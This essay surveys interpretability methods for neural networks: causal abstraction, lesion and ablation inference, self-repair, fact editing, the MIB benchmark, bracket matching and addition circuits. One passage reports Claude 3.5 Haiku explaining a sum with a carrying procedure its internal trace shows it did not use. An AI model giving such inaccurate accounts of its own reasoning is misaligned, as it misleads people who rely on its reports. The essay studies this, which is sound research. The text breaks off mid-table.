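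The non-linear map also scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights. The researchers then tested Pythia, a family of small language models from 2023, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm first checks whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, and then picks the name that the second half of the sentence hasn't mentioned yet. Of the models compared by size, only the two larger ones learned the task, but the non-linear map matched the algorithm to models of every size, and perfectly to untrained ones.

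An untrained model that can't complete these sentences isn't running an algorithm for completing them. These experiments therefore give a stronger reason for caution than the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task. But not every search succeeded. For Premack's task, a third algorithm, which copies the first object and then does everything else in one step, scored about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small to match this algorithm to the network. Geiger and colleagues emphasise how hard these redescriptions were to learn, but that is true only of the third algorithm.

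### Limits on what counts as a match

One response is to allow only simple redescriptions, such as rotations. In the Pythia experiments, rotations came close to a perfect match only with the fully trained largest model, and their scores rose roughly as the model got better at the task. The restriction would also exclude the redescription that revealed the missing step in the second circuit, because whether D1 and D2 are equal isn't a rotation of their values.

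Restricting the search to rotations is hard to justify. If networks store information only in straight directions, rotations will find all of it. But Geiger and colleagues describe small networks, trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, that store each symbol in the direction of their activity and its position in the size of that activity. No rotation separates the two. Geiger and colleagues know of no trained large language model where researchers have shown that a step depends on this kind of non-linear storage, whereas Sutter and colleagues think the evidence increasingly counts against a purely linear view. They say their own Pythia results still draw them to the linear view, but they can't give a formal reason for it. Limiting the redescriptions may hide real steps, but without a limit we can find steps that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation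 dilemma.

Geiger and colleagues respond by separating implementation from explanation. They accept that a network implements an algorithm even when the match depends on a contrived redescription, because we can still use the redescription to control the network. That is enough if we only want to control one network on a fixed list of inputs, but we nearly always want to know what a system will do with inputs we haven't tried. A child who compares pairs of shapes and faces by Premack's algorithm should also be able to compare arrows that point up or down, once they can tell the two directions apart. If the child can't, we should doubt that the algorithm describes what they learned.

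A contrived match gives us no reason to expect this, because it may not extend to new inputs. For example, when Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, it scored low. They agree that generalisation should play a large part in judging a match. The test isn't perfect, since their maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, and they can't fully explain why.

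I think the reply successfully defends computational explanation, but it leaves the word "implements" with little meaning. If almost every network implements almost every algorithm for its task, we learn very little from finding that a network implements a particular one, and we may learn nothing from finding that a step occurs in a particular layer. To infer anything about the parts from such a claim, we need the stricter notion, in which the match uses features that the network itself relies on.

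*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) tries to make the stricter notion more precise. A consistency score can't by itself rule out contrived matches, so the paper recommends three precautions: requiring different steps to use separate groups of variables, penalising matches that ignore real causal influences, and changing several variables at once to catch interactions that single changes miss. According to the paper, these reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

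Restricting the search to rotations may not be enough either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. If we add a neuron that is −1 when the subject is a man and +1 when it is a woman, and don't connect it to any later part of the model, the model behaves exactly as before. But a search can now combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb.

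Suppose the direction has the value −0.5 for "is" and +0.5 for "are". For "The man next to the counter", the gender neuron is −1 and the direction's value is −0.5. For "The woman next to the counter", they are +1 and −0.5. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, one of the new coordinates depends on the sum of the two values. Replacing that coordinate in the first sentence with its value from the second adds 1 to both of the first sentence's values, which become 0 and +0.5, so the model writes "are". The model never uses the gender neuron, but this result makes it look as though the subject's gender controls whether the verb is plural.

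We could spot the mistake in this example by checking the model's ordinary output, because the model still writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter". That check wouldn't help if the unused neuron recorded whether the subject was plural, because the false match would then predict the right verb. The paper credits Makelov and colleagues with a similar example from 2024.

The 2026 paper also reports finding these combinations in trained models, for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. It calls them parasite features and concludes that a high score under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful match. We also need to know that the two directions in a match work together when nobody is intervening. This is easy to check for a neuron that connects to nothing, but most directions in a trained model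 have some effect on others. The paper acknowledges that it is hard even to define what it would mean for two of them to operate independently.

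## What does it show when changing one part changes the behaviour?

If a model can no longer finish a sentence after a researcher disables an attention head, the researcher may be tempted to conclude that the head finishes sentences. Neurologists have long drawn similar conclusions about brains from patients who lost an ability after a stroke or an operation. Both infer what a part is for from how behaviour changes when that part is altered or damaged.

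Inferring what a part does from the effect of changing it can lead to mistakes. The change can stop a behaviour that the part didn't perform, or leave intact a behaviour that the part normally contributes to. And the best place to change a piece of information may not be where the system stores it.

### A radio that howls

By 1961, the psychologist Richard Gregory was warning brain researchers not to infer a part's function from what happens when it is removed. His example, which he retells in an interview for Web of Stories, was a radio. Removing a part may make the radio howl, but it doesn't follow that the part was a howl suppressor. An amplifier can howl when some of its output leaks back to its input and gets louder each time round. A part that steadies the voltage may prevent this even if it wasn't put there to do so.

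Gregory thinks many neurologists make the howl-suppressor mistake. When a piece of brain is removed or lost and a new symptom appears, they conclude that the missing piece had been holding the symptom back. In his view, the brain is now a different machine. The remaining parts work in a changed environment, so each may do something it didn't do before. He accepts that vision and memory, very broadly, have their own places in the brain, but he objects to working out what each place does by removing it. He thinks brain scans that show which regions become active raise the same problem.

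Block's multiplier can go wrong like the radio. One of its parts only checks whether the counter has reached 0, and has no access to the running total. If that part breaks, the total for 3 × 4 goes past 12 to 15, 18 and 21. Someone who knew only this might wrongly call the part a "15 suppressor".

### Is there a Donkey Kong transistor?

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers fully understand. It ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. They simulated all 3,510 of its switching transistors and treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. They then disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether the system still reached the first picture of each game.

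| Games that failed | Transistors | Share of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

A neuroscientist who found 186 neurons like these might call them *Donkey Kong* cells. Jonas and Kording call that conclusion grossly misleading, because the transistors perform simple functions, such as adding, that aren't specific to any game. The three games are different programs that use the chip's operations on different numbers. Suppose that one transistor helps pass a carry from the fourth column of an adder to the fifth, and that only *Donkey Kong* needs such a carry before its first picture. Disabling the transistor would then stop *Donkey Kong* but not the other two games.

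The label also depends on which games were tested. Jonas and Kording had a fourth game, *Asteroids*, but used only the three that reliably drove the graphics chip. If disabling a supposed *Donkey Kong* transistor had also stopped *Asteroids*, the transistor would have lost that label, even though the chip's design was the same.

Neuropsychologists especially trust *double dissociations*, in which one patient loses ability A but keeps B, and another loses B but keeps A. This pattern rules out the possibility that A is just the harder task. But if disabling one transistor stopped only *Donkey Kong* and disabling another stopped only *Space Invaders*, the two would form a perfect double dissociation, even though neither transistor's function is to run a particular game. The pattern shows that two behaviours depend on partly different parts, but not that either behaviour has a part of its own.

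The 1,565 transistors in the top row may have been in use, because a transistor that is already on whenever it matters will work normally when forced on. Forcing the transistors off instead might have sorted them differently. Researchers face the same choice when they decide what value to put in place of a disabled component in a neural network.

Jonas and Kording suggest how the experiment could have taught them more. They could have made the processor repeat a single arithmetic operation, or controlled exactly which code it was running when they disabled a transistor. Knowing that processors contain adders would also have helped, because they could then have looked for one. All these suggestions replace a vague behaviour, "starts the game", with a step that a part might perform.

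Choosing larger parts also helps, but only to a limited extent. In Brown's *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014), a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that have suffered hammer blows, picks out the few whose only fault is in their video output, and finds that they all have damage to the video card. She correctly concludes that the video card is necessary for the picture. Similar work on hard disks and USB ports gives her an accurate map of the machine, but she still has no idea how it computes anything. Jonas and Kording also accept that destroying the whole graphics chip might roughly separate one function from another, but they wouldn't call the result understanding.

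Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, respond with a stricter test. Someone who claims to understand a circuit should be able to name the smallest set of changes that would make it do something else. For example, starting the running total at 1 makes Block's multiplier give one more than the right answer. For 3 × 4, the total is then 4, 7, 10 and finally 13. You could work out this change from the algorithm's steps, but not from a list of the parts whose loss stops the machine.

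They also require the understanding to fit into a short summary, so that nobody can pass by storing a copy of the circuit and trying every change. A test this strict is sometimes impossible to pass. Gurushankar and Grover prove that, for some classes of problem, no program could find the right changes in every case, although they give simple examples in which it can be done.

### Do the undamaged parts carry on as before?

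Gregory's point that a damaged machine is a different machine became a dispute among psychologists in the 1990s. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, identified the assumption at issue as *locality*, the idea that undamaged components go on working as they did before the damage. Researchers generally assume this when they infer how the normal mind works from what a patient can't do. If the assumption holds, whatever the patient has lost is what the damaged component used to do.

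The locality assumption makes sense if the mind consists of modules that each use only their own limited information, because damage to one would then have little effect on the others. Farah argued that the assumption is probably not correct in general. Farah prefers the view that processing in the brain is interactive, graded and spread over many units.

One of Farah's three cases concerns attention. People with damage to the parietal lobe on one side of the brain can be very slow to notice an object on the opposite side of space if something has just drawn their attention to the same side as the damage. This trouble disengaging attention could arise even if no component of the normal brain has the job of disengaging it. If the two sides simply compete for attention, damage weakens one of them, which then loses badly whenever the other has a head start. Reasoning by subtraction, however,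 would lead us to conclude that the damage had destroyed a component that disengages attention.

Another case concerns patients who lose much of their knowledge of living things but still know about tools and furniture. Farah and James McClelland had built a network with one group of units for what things look like and another for what they do or are for. It had no component for living things, but its knowledge of them relied more heavily on appearance, so damage to the visual units harmed that knowledge most. The damage also made the network worse at recalling what animals do, because the intact units that held this information depended on support from the visual units to work properly.

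Farah's third case is about patients who can't say whose face they are looking at but respond in ways that suggest some recognition. Farah's interactive account can explain this by damage to the recognition system, which might still work well enough to affect indirect tests but not well enough for the patient to name the face. We therefore need not infer that these patients have lost a separate component for conscious recognition.

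The replies to Farah conceded a great deal. According to the commentary *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994), many neuropsychologists had already seen the problem with assuming locality, and much recent theory avoided the assumption. The commentary objected to Farah's alternative, because giving up locality doesn't require believing that the brain spreads each piece of information over many units. For example, one unit could stand for one object and still behave differently after its neighbours have died.

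Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997), in *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, found Farah's argument too imprecise to evaluate, though they didn't claim that Farah was wrong. They asked in what sense Farah's own computer models violated locality. Crusio (1997), in *Neuropsychological inference using a microphrenological approach does not need a locality assumption*, thought the case convincing but complained that it left researchers without a new strategy. Crusio suggested studying natural differences between individuals in brain anatomy and behaviour, together with genetic methods, which would require no assumptions about how a brain reacts to damage.

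So these critics' arguments don't justify the method of subtraction, but a more demanding kind of lesion inference, which Farah also practises, is still defensible. A researcher proposes a model of the whole system, damages the model, lets the remaining parts react, and compares the result with the patient's behaviour. The comparison is then evidence about the whole model, including its assumptions about the undamaged parts.

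### Damage that leaves little trace

The remaining parts can also hide the damage. When three computers vote on the answer to 3 × 4, switching off any one of them doesn't change the result. A researcher who switched them off one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, even though switching off two would ruin the vote.

Language models have something similar, although nobody designed it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". They found attention heads that copy "Mary" to the output. When they disabled these heads, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%, because other heads did more of the copying.

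We can see how much such compensation hides by comparing a head's direct effect with its total effect. The *direct effect* is what the head's output adds to the score of a word. The *total effect* is how much the score changes when we disable the head and let every later component react. Suppose a head adds 3 points to the score of "Prize" after "Nobel Peace". If we disable it and the score falls by only 1 point, later components have made up the other 2.

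McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled an attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model while it was recalling a fact, and found that a later attention layer often compensated. They named this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grew new heads. Some late MLP layers, which normally reduced the score of the leading word, also reduced it less after the attention layer was disabled. The effect appeared in models trained without dropout, so it does not depend on that technique, which rewards backups by randomly switching off parts of a network during training.

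In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) disabled single heads in several families of models, using ordinary training text instead of a narrow set of prompts. They found self-repair there too, but it was incomplete, and the amount restored varied between prompts, sometimes pushing the score past its original value.

Part of the repair came from the step in which a transformer rescales its final activity to a standard size before converting it into scores. Suppose the activity is 6 in the direction that favours "Prize" and 8 at right angles to it, giving a length of 10. Rescaling it to length 1 turns the 6 into 0.6. If a head supplied half of the 6, we would expect disabling it to reduce the 0.6 to 0.3. But disabling the head also shrinks the length to about 8.5, so rescaling turns the remaining 3 into about 0.35. This restores some of the lost effect,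 although no other component has taken over the head's work. Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling could repair up to about 30% of a head's direct effect.

They also traced some of the repair to small sets of neurons that normally lower the score of the word the model is about to choose, and that lower it less when the head is disabled. This can have the same effect on the score as a spare head that copies the missing name, but only the spare head performs the step that the researcher removed. So a small total effect from disabling a part doesn't show that the part was unimportant or that another part does the same job.

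### Where a model keeps a fact and where to change it

Ablation starts with a working system and breaks something. We can also break the system first and see which part restores the behaviour. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, did this with a method they called *causal tracing*:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and save all its activations as it predicts "Seattle".
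2. Run the prompt again, but add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that the model loses the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, put back a single saved activation, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

They tried this on about a thousand facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation at the subject's last token ("Needle" in this example) recovered as much as 8.7 points, at layer 15. At that token, the MLPs contributed much more to the recovery than attention did. Meng and colleagues concluded that the MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about the subject. They then changed the weights of one such MLP so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it answered related questions accordingly.

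In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the successful edits confirmed the tracing. If tracing finds the layer where a model stores a fact, edits to that layer should work better than edits elsewhere. They traced individual facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and edited the same facts at various layers. Some layers were much better to edit than others, but the tracing results for a fact barely helped predict which ones. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little.

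Every layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so an edit to an early layer and an edit to a later one can both push the total towards "Rome". A strong enough push will outweigh whatever the other layers add. In the same way, we can make a cash register show 75 instead of 85 by turning the tens wheel of its display, without touching the wheel that holds the carry. This shows that the display wheel can control the output, but not that the register stores the carry there.

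The result shows that an edit's success is poor evidence about where the model normally retrieves a fact, though it leaves open whether tracing is right about that. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) made the point about edits more sharply by searching for the best possible edit at a given set of locations. In one of their tests, the best edits at randomly chosen locations worked as well as retraining the whole model. We can't learn much about a location from an edit's success there if the edit would have succeeded almost anywhere.

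Localisation can still be useful for editing, depending on what the researcher localises. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, first posted in 2024) compared editing components that mattered for the final output with editing components that seemed to look up facts about the subject. Edits to the lookup components held up better when the researchers rephrased the question, and the removed facts were harder to retrain into the model. Hase and colleagues used tracing, which measures how much an activation matters to the answer. That may be why tracing was a poor guide to editing, though the two studies also differ in other ways.

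### Direct and complex localisation

When changing one part changes the behaviour, researchers can conclude at least that the part makes a difference to that behaviour, in that system, under those conditions and with that kind of change. This is a real discovery, but people usually also want to say what the part does. A distinction from the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson is useful here.

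In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), Bechtel and Richardson describe how scientists try to explain what a system does by assigning activities to its parts. In *direct localisation*, they assign the whole activity to one component. The phrenologist Franz Joseph Gall, for example, gave each mental faculty its own organ in the brain. In *complex localisation*, scientists break the activity into different tasks and then look for the components that perform each one. Direct localisation can be a reasonable first guess and is sometimes right, as with a video card, but even then we still have to ask how the component performs the activity.

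The claim that the carry wheel adds is a direct localisation, and it is false. The claim that the column wheels add digits and the carry wheel holds the carry is a complex localisation. Suppose someone jams the carry wheel in the "no carry" position.

| Sum | Correct total | Total with the wheel jammed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 + 42 | 73 | 73 |
| 24 + 35 | 59 | 59 |
| 37 + 48 | 85 | 75 |
| 26 + 57 | 83 | 73 |

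If we record only that the register now makes mistakes, the experiment supports both claims equally. But the pattern of mistakes supports the complex claim. Sums that need no carry are still correct, and the others are exactly 10 too low. If the jammed wheel did all the adding, it would be hard to explain why half the sums still come out right.

So a researcher can use lesions to learn what a part does, provided they already have a breakdown of the task that predicts which mistakes will occur. Jonas and Kording had no such breakdown for starting a game. Interchange interventions make the predictions easier to test, because the researcher can change the carry without jamming any part.

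In a neural network, a claim about the steps of a computation and a claim about what particular components do can each be true without the other. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who apply Marr's levels to neural networks, give an example from grammar. One claim is that a model finds the subject of a sentence, works out whether it is singular or plural, and chooses the verb to match. Another is that certain neurons encode whether the subject is singular or plural.

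### Scoring components and algorithms separately

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that separates these two kinds of finding. It has one track for methods that find the components and connections responsible for a task, and another for methods that find a step of a proposed algorithm. The tasks include choosing the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, and answering multiple-choice questions. The models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B, all much smaller than the leading models of 2026.

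The first track scores circuits. A method ranks a model's connections by importance, and the benchmark keeps the top-ranked ones and gives the rest the activity they would have on a different input. Let *m* be how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the answer for the other input. The circuit's *faithfulness* is

(*m* for the circuit − *m* with no circuit) ÷ (*m* for the whole model − *m* with no circuit).

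If the whole model scores the right answer 4 points above the wrong one, the circuit scores it 2 points above, and a model with every connection exchanged scores it 4 points below, the circuit's faithfulness is (2 + 4) ÷ (4 + 4), or 0.75. The benchmark measures faithfulness for circuits that contain between 0.1% and 100% of the connections, and takes the average distance from 1. A perfect method would score 0, and randomly chosen circuits score around 0.7.

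That distance counts components that hurt the right answer as well as those that help, because leaving out either kind makes the circuit behave differently from the model. A separate score rewards only helpful components. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the distance is the better score for explaining the model's full algorithm.

The second track uses interchange interventions. The proposed algorithm for addition has a variable that holds the carry. The sum 17 + 25 needs a carry and 30 + 47 doesn't, so replacing the first sum's carry value with the second's should change the model's answer to the first sum from 42 to 32. A method has to find activity in the model that produces this change when it is replaced.

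For multiple-choice questions, the proposed algorithm works out the position of the right answer and then fetches the letter at that position. Suppose the choices are A, B, C and D, and the model is about to answer D. In another question, the choices are Q, R, S and T, and the answer is R. If we replace the activity that holds the position in the first question with the matching activity from the other question, the model should answer B, the second choice in the first list. If we instead replace the activity that holds the finished answer, it should answer R.

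Here are the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The circuit scores come from the method that did best overall, which estimates the effect of exchanging each connection's activity without running every exchange separately. The scores for steps come from distributed alignment search, which looks for a step in a rotated version of the model's activity.

| Task | Circuit's distance from the model (0 is best) | Step of the algorithm | Correct predictions, average over layers | Correct predictions, best layer |
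|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting | 0.00 | The carry (addition only) | 54% | 65% |
| Questions about an object's colour | 0.14 | Position of the answer | 77% | 91% |
| Easy science questions | 0.11 | Position of the answer | 74% | 84% |

Of the tasks tested, arithmetic matches an algorithm least well, even though its circuit is the best. The method found that even a small fraction of the model's connections can reproduce its preference for the right answer almost perfectly. Llama also answers 96% of the additions correctly. Yet Mueller and colleagues see only faint signs of a carry in Llama, and none in Gemma 2, a smaller model from Google. They suggest that these models may not carry at all, or may store the carry in a way that no rotation can separate. The circuit score alone therefore doesn't show how Llama adds.

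Results also depend on which step a method is used to find. When the step was the finished answer to a multiple-choice question, even the crudest method, exchanging all the activity at one token position in one layer, scored 100% in Llama's best layer. This is unsurprising, because activity near the end of the network more or less amounts to the answer. Finding the correct answer's place among the choices is a better test of whether the model follows the proposed steps, and the crude method scored only 68% on it in its best layer.

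One result from the circuit track may reflect the trouble with testing parts one at a time. Measuring the exact effect of each connection separately did slightly better than estimating it on the task of choosing names in GPT-2 Small, with a distance of 0.02 against 0.03. On the same task in Qwen 2.5, another small model, the exact method did much worse, scoring 0.49 against 0.02, though it should have done better. Mueller and colleagues think this may be partly because the exact method was so slow that they gave it fewer examples. They also point out that the effect of changing one connection is an imperfect guide to the effect of changing many together. A method that learns to switch off many connections at once did well on this task (0.03), though it wasn't the best overall.

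The benchmark also tested sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for rewriting a network's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features did no better than the plain dimensions of the activity, although researchers had hoped they would correspond to meaningful steps better than neurons do. Distributed alignment search, which uses the proposed algorithm during its search, did best. The units that matter may also be directions within components rather than whole components. In the task of choosing names, Mueller and colleagues could partly separate two signals, the repeated name and its position, by assigning them to different attention heads, but they got better results with directions within the heads.

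Other researchers then tried to beat these scores. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), entrants improved results on the circuit track by combining several methods or filtering out components with unstable contributions. Entrants on the algorithm track made substantial gains with non-linear methods. Those gains could mean that models store some steps in ways rotations miss. But Sutter and colleagues used a non-linear map to match an algorithm to untrained networks, so a higher score from a more flexible method may also reflect what the method itself can compute. The benchmark offers some protection against this because it scores entries on private examples. Its private sentences about giving and receiving use names and objects that aren't in the public ones, and Sutter and colleagues' maps did poorly on new names.

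## Can a network solve a task by a procedure that none of its parts reveals?

If networks trained on the same task ended up with similar parts, a researcher could learn what an attention head does in one and look for the same head in the others. Bracket matching is a good task for testing whether networks develop similar parts, because its standard algorithm is simple and mathematicians can work out which networks will succeed at it.

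### Brackets that cancel out

Brackets are balanced when each closing bracket matches the most recent one that is still open, so "{()}" is balanced and "({)}" isn't. A network that predicts brackets one at a time has to keep track of which ones are open. After "( { } {", for example, the only closing bracket it may write is "}". The standard algorithm keeps the open brackets in a stack. It puts each opening bracket on top and removes it when the matching closing bracket appears, so the top bracket always determines which closing bracket can come next.

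Some attention heads seem to follow this algorithm. A head divides its attention among the tokens so far, and researchers had found heads in bracket-matching networks that attend mostly to the last open bracket, which is the top of the stack. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether we should expect to find such heads. They call a method myopic if it examines one component at a time.

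They studied two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth (the number of brackets open at that point). Under some technical assumptions, they proved that such a network can be right for texts of every length only if the two brackets of a matched pair cancel each other out in the second layer. They also showed how to build networks that meet this condition and solve the task. The proof uses the fact that a matched pair doesn't change what may come next. If each pair had even a small effect, we could keep inserting "()" into the text until the combined effect outweighed that of the bracket that is still open.

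Many attention patterns meet the condition, including one that weights every token equally. In simplified terms, equal weighting can work because each opening bracket adds 1 to a tally for its type and depth, and the matching closing bracket subtracts 1.

| Bracket | Round, depth 1 | Curly, depth 2 | Round, depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | +1 | | |
| { | | +1 | |
| } | | −1 | |
| { | | +1 | |
| ( | | | +1 |
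| ) | | | −1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Two totals are nonzero, and the deeper one is for a curly bracket, so the following MLP can compute that "}" may come next. A head that attends equally to all tokens averages the numbers instead of adding them, but each average is 0 exactly when the corresponding total is 0.

This head's attention pattern is the same for every text of the same length, whatever brackets the text contains. The useful computation is in what the head passes on and in the layers before and after it.

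The network doesn't run the stack algorithm either, although its tallies show which brackets are in the stack at each point. The stack algorithm gets each stack from the previous one by adding or removing a bracket, whereas the network computes the tallies for each position afresh from all the brackets up to that point.

Wen and colleagues proved a similar result about weights. They considered two transformers that do different things and a third, much larger one with random weights. We can almost certainly make the third network closely imitate either of the other two by setting some of its weights to 0. We can also choose any one of its weight matrices (the tables of numbers by which a network multiplies its activations) and make it identical in both imitations. Someone who saw only that matrix couldn't tell which imitation it came from.

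### What training produces

These proofs show that such networks exist, but training might still tend to produce ones with readable parts. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on texts of fewer than 28 brackets, with two types of bracket and at most four open at once. All of them chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time. Most didn't have the stack-like pattern, and networks that differed only in their random starting weights ended up with different patterns. On a measure of how much two patterns differ, 40 such networks averaged 2.20, not far below the 2.85 for random patterns. Networks that had to attend equally to everything were still right more than 99% of the time.

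When the researchers fixed the first layer's output to a simple code for type and depth, the patterns varied much less, and the average difference fell to 0.24. So we may be able to predict what a part will look like if we know enough about the parts around it.

On texts of 400 to 500 brackets, the networks fell well short of perfect accuracy, which suggests they hadn't learned a fully general procedure. Among networks with a fixed first layer, those whose matched pairs cancelled better tended to do better on long texts. Wen and colleagues then trained networks with a penalty for changing their predictions when matched brackets were added to the front of the text. In these networks, the pairs cancelled better and accuracy on long texts improved.

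Whether pairs cancel depends on both the code the first layer produces and what the second layer does with it, so we can't see it in any single attention pattern or matrix. But we can measure it by studying the two layers together, and the result helps us predict how well the network will work.

Even a readable attention pattern can be misleading. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to copy a text of brackets. Copying doesn't require matching brackets, and the network can do it without attention because the residual stream carries each token forward from layer to layer. Yet the head in one layer attended to closing brackets, which might suggest that the network was matching pairs.

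Wen and colleagues don't rule out understanding a trained transformer. They say their results are compatible with research on circuits, which studies how components work together, and they accept that readable patterns sometimes emerge and may matter. They contrast two 2019 studies of attention heads in language networks. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads one at a time, the most important head in a layer usually had no recognisable pattern. Voita and colleagues removed heads while letting the rest adapt, and most of the remaining heads had recognisable functions, such as attending to rare words. Readable heads may therefore be important once the others have adapted, but their functions may by then differ from those they had in the original network.

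### Three accounts of addition

Three groups of researchers have looked inside language models doing addition and have described quite different procedures, so there is no agreed solution to compare the parts with.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied two versions of Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Using interchange interventions between problems such as 226 − 68 and 21 + 17, they found that a few attention heads copy information about the problem to the last position, where MLPs in the middle and later layers produce the answer. In Llama 3 8B, this circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance and needed only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those MLP layers.

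Most of these neurons follow narrow rules. One neuron responds to subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Suppose another raises the scores of all numbers ending in 8. Together they raise the scores of 158, 168 and 178 the most, and a third neuron that did the same for answers between 155 and 165 would be enough to pick out 158, the right answer to 226 − 68.

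The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to a rule. When they disabled all the neurons that followed a given rule, accuracy on the problems the rule covered fell by 29 points on average, from 95%, and it usually fell less on other problems. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use an unordered "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb, rather than running a robust algorithm or simply remembering the answers.

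Llama's errors don't seem to come from a shortage of rules. On average, more of the rule-following neurons were relevant to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1 8B, but argue that the models do run an algorithm. Of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98%.

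Kantamneni and Tegmark found that these models represent a number by its position on a line and on four circles, which have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, for example, 6, 16 and 36 are all at the same point. A model could add two numbers by adding their angles on each circle. To add 36 and 59 on the circle with period 10, where each unit is 36 degrees, it would add 216 degrees for the 6 and 324 degrees for the 9. The sum is 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. On the circle with period 100, the result is 95. The number 195 has the same position as 95 on all four circles, so the model needs the line to tell them apart.

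According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J does this in four stages:

1. It represents each number on the circles and the line, at that number's own position in the text.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy these representations to the last position.
3. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to produce the circles and the line for the sum.
4. MLPs in layers 19 to 27, and a few attention heads, turn this into the answer.

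To check that GPT-J uses the circles, the researchers ran it on a problem with one number changed, then put back a simplified version of the original number's activation that contained only the circles and the line. At the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 for the full activation and 3.09 for a version that used powers of the number instead of circles. So the circles seem to contain most of the information about a number that the model uses to add.

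How the third stage works is less clear. GPT-J could combine the circles with a trigonometric identity, cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, but Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate this calculation in the model. They also acknowledge that the models could be using rotation alongside other methods, and their evidence for rotation was weaker in Llama than in the other two models. Earlier researchers had found two different algorithms in small transformers that add numbers on circles, so finding the circles doesn't show which algorithm a model uses.

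In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers studied a more capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. Using the method from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues), they replaced the model's MLPs with a more readable substitute that had 30 million features, and traced how those features affected one another. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the trace showed two paths.

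- **The approximate path** combined "near 36" with "near 60" to get "near 92".
- **The last-digit path** combined "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get "ends in 5".

The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer. The last-digit path worked like a memorised table of single-digit sums.

The substitute doesn't reproduce Haiku perfectly, and Lindsey and colleagues report that their traces gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. So they also tested some of their findings by changing the activity in Haiku itself. In one case, Haiku was completing a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The correct year is 1995, because each volume's year is its number plus 1959. Features for adding 6 and 9 were active here too, although the text didn't mention addition. When the researchers replaced them with features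 for adding 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998 instead.

The researchers also asked Haiku how it had worked out 36 + 59. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the trace for this conversation contained the same features as before, which don't form a procedure for carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that models learn to explain sums by imitating explanations in their training data, and learn to do sums by a separate process. A system's description of its algorithm is another of its outputs, and we can't assume that the steps that produced the answer also produced the description.

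### Do these accounts conflict?

| | Models | What the parts do | What the whole does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and 70B | Apply narrow rules | Combines many rules in no particular order |
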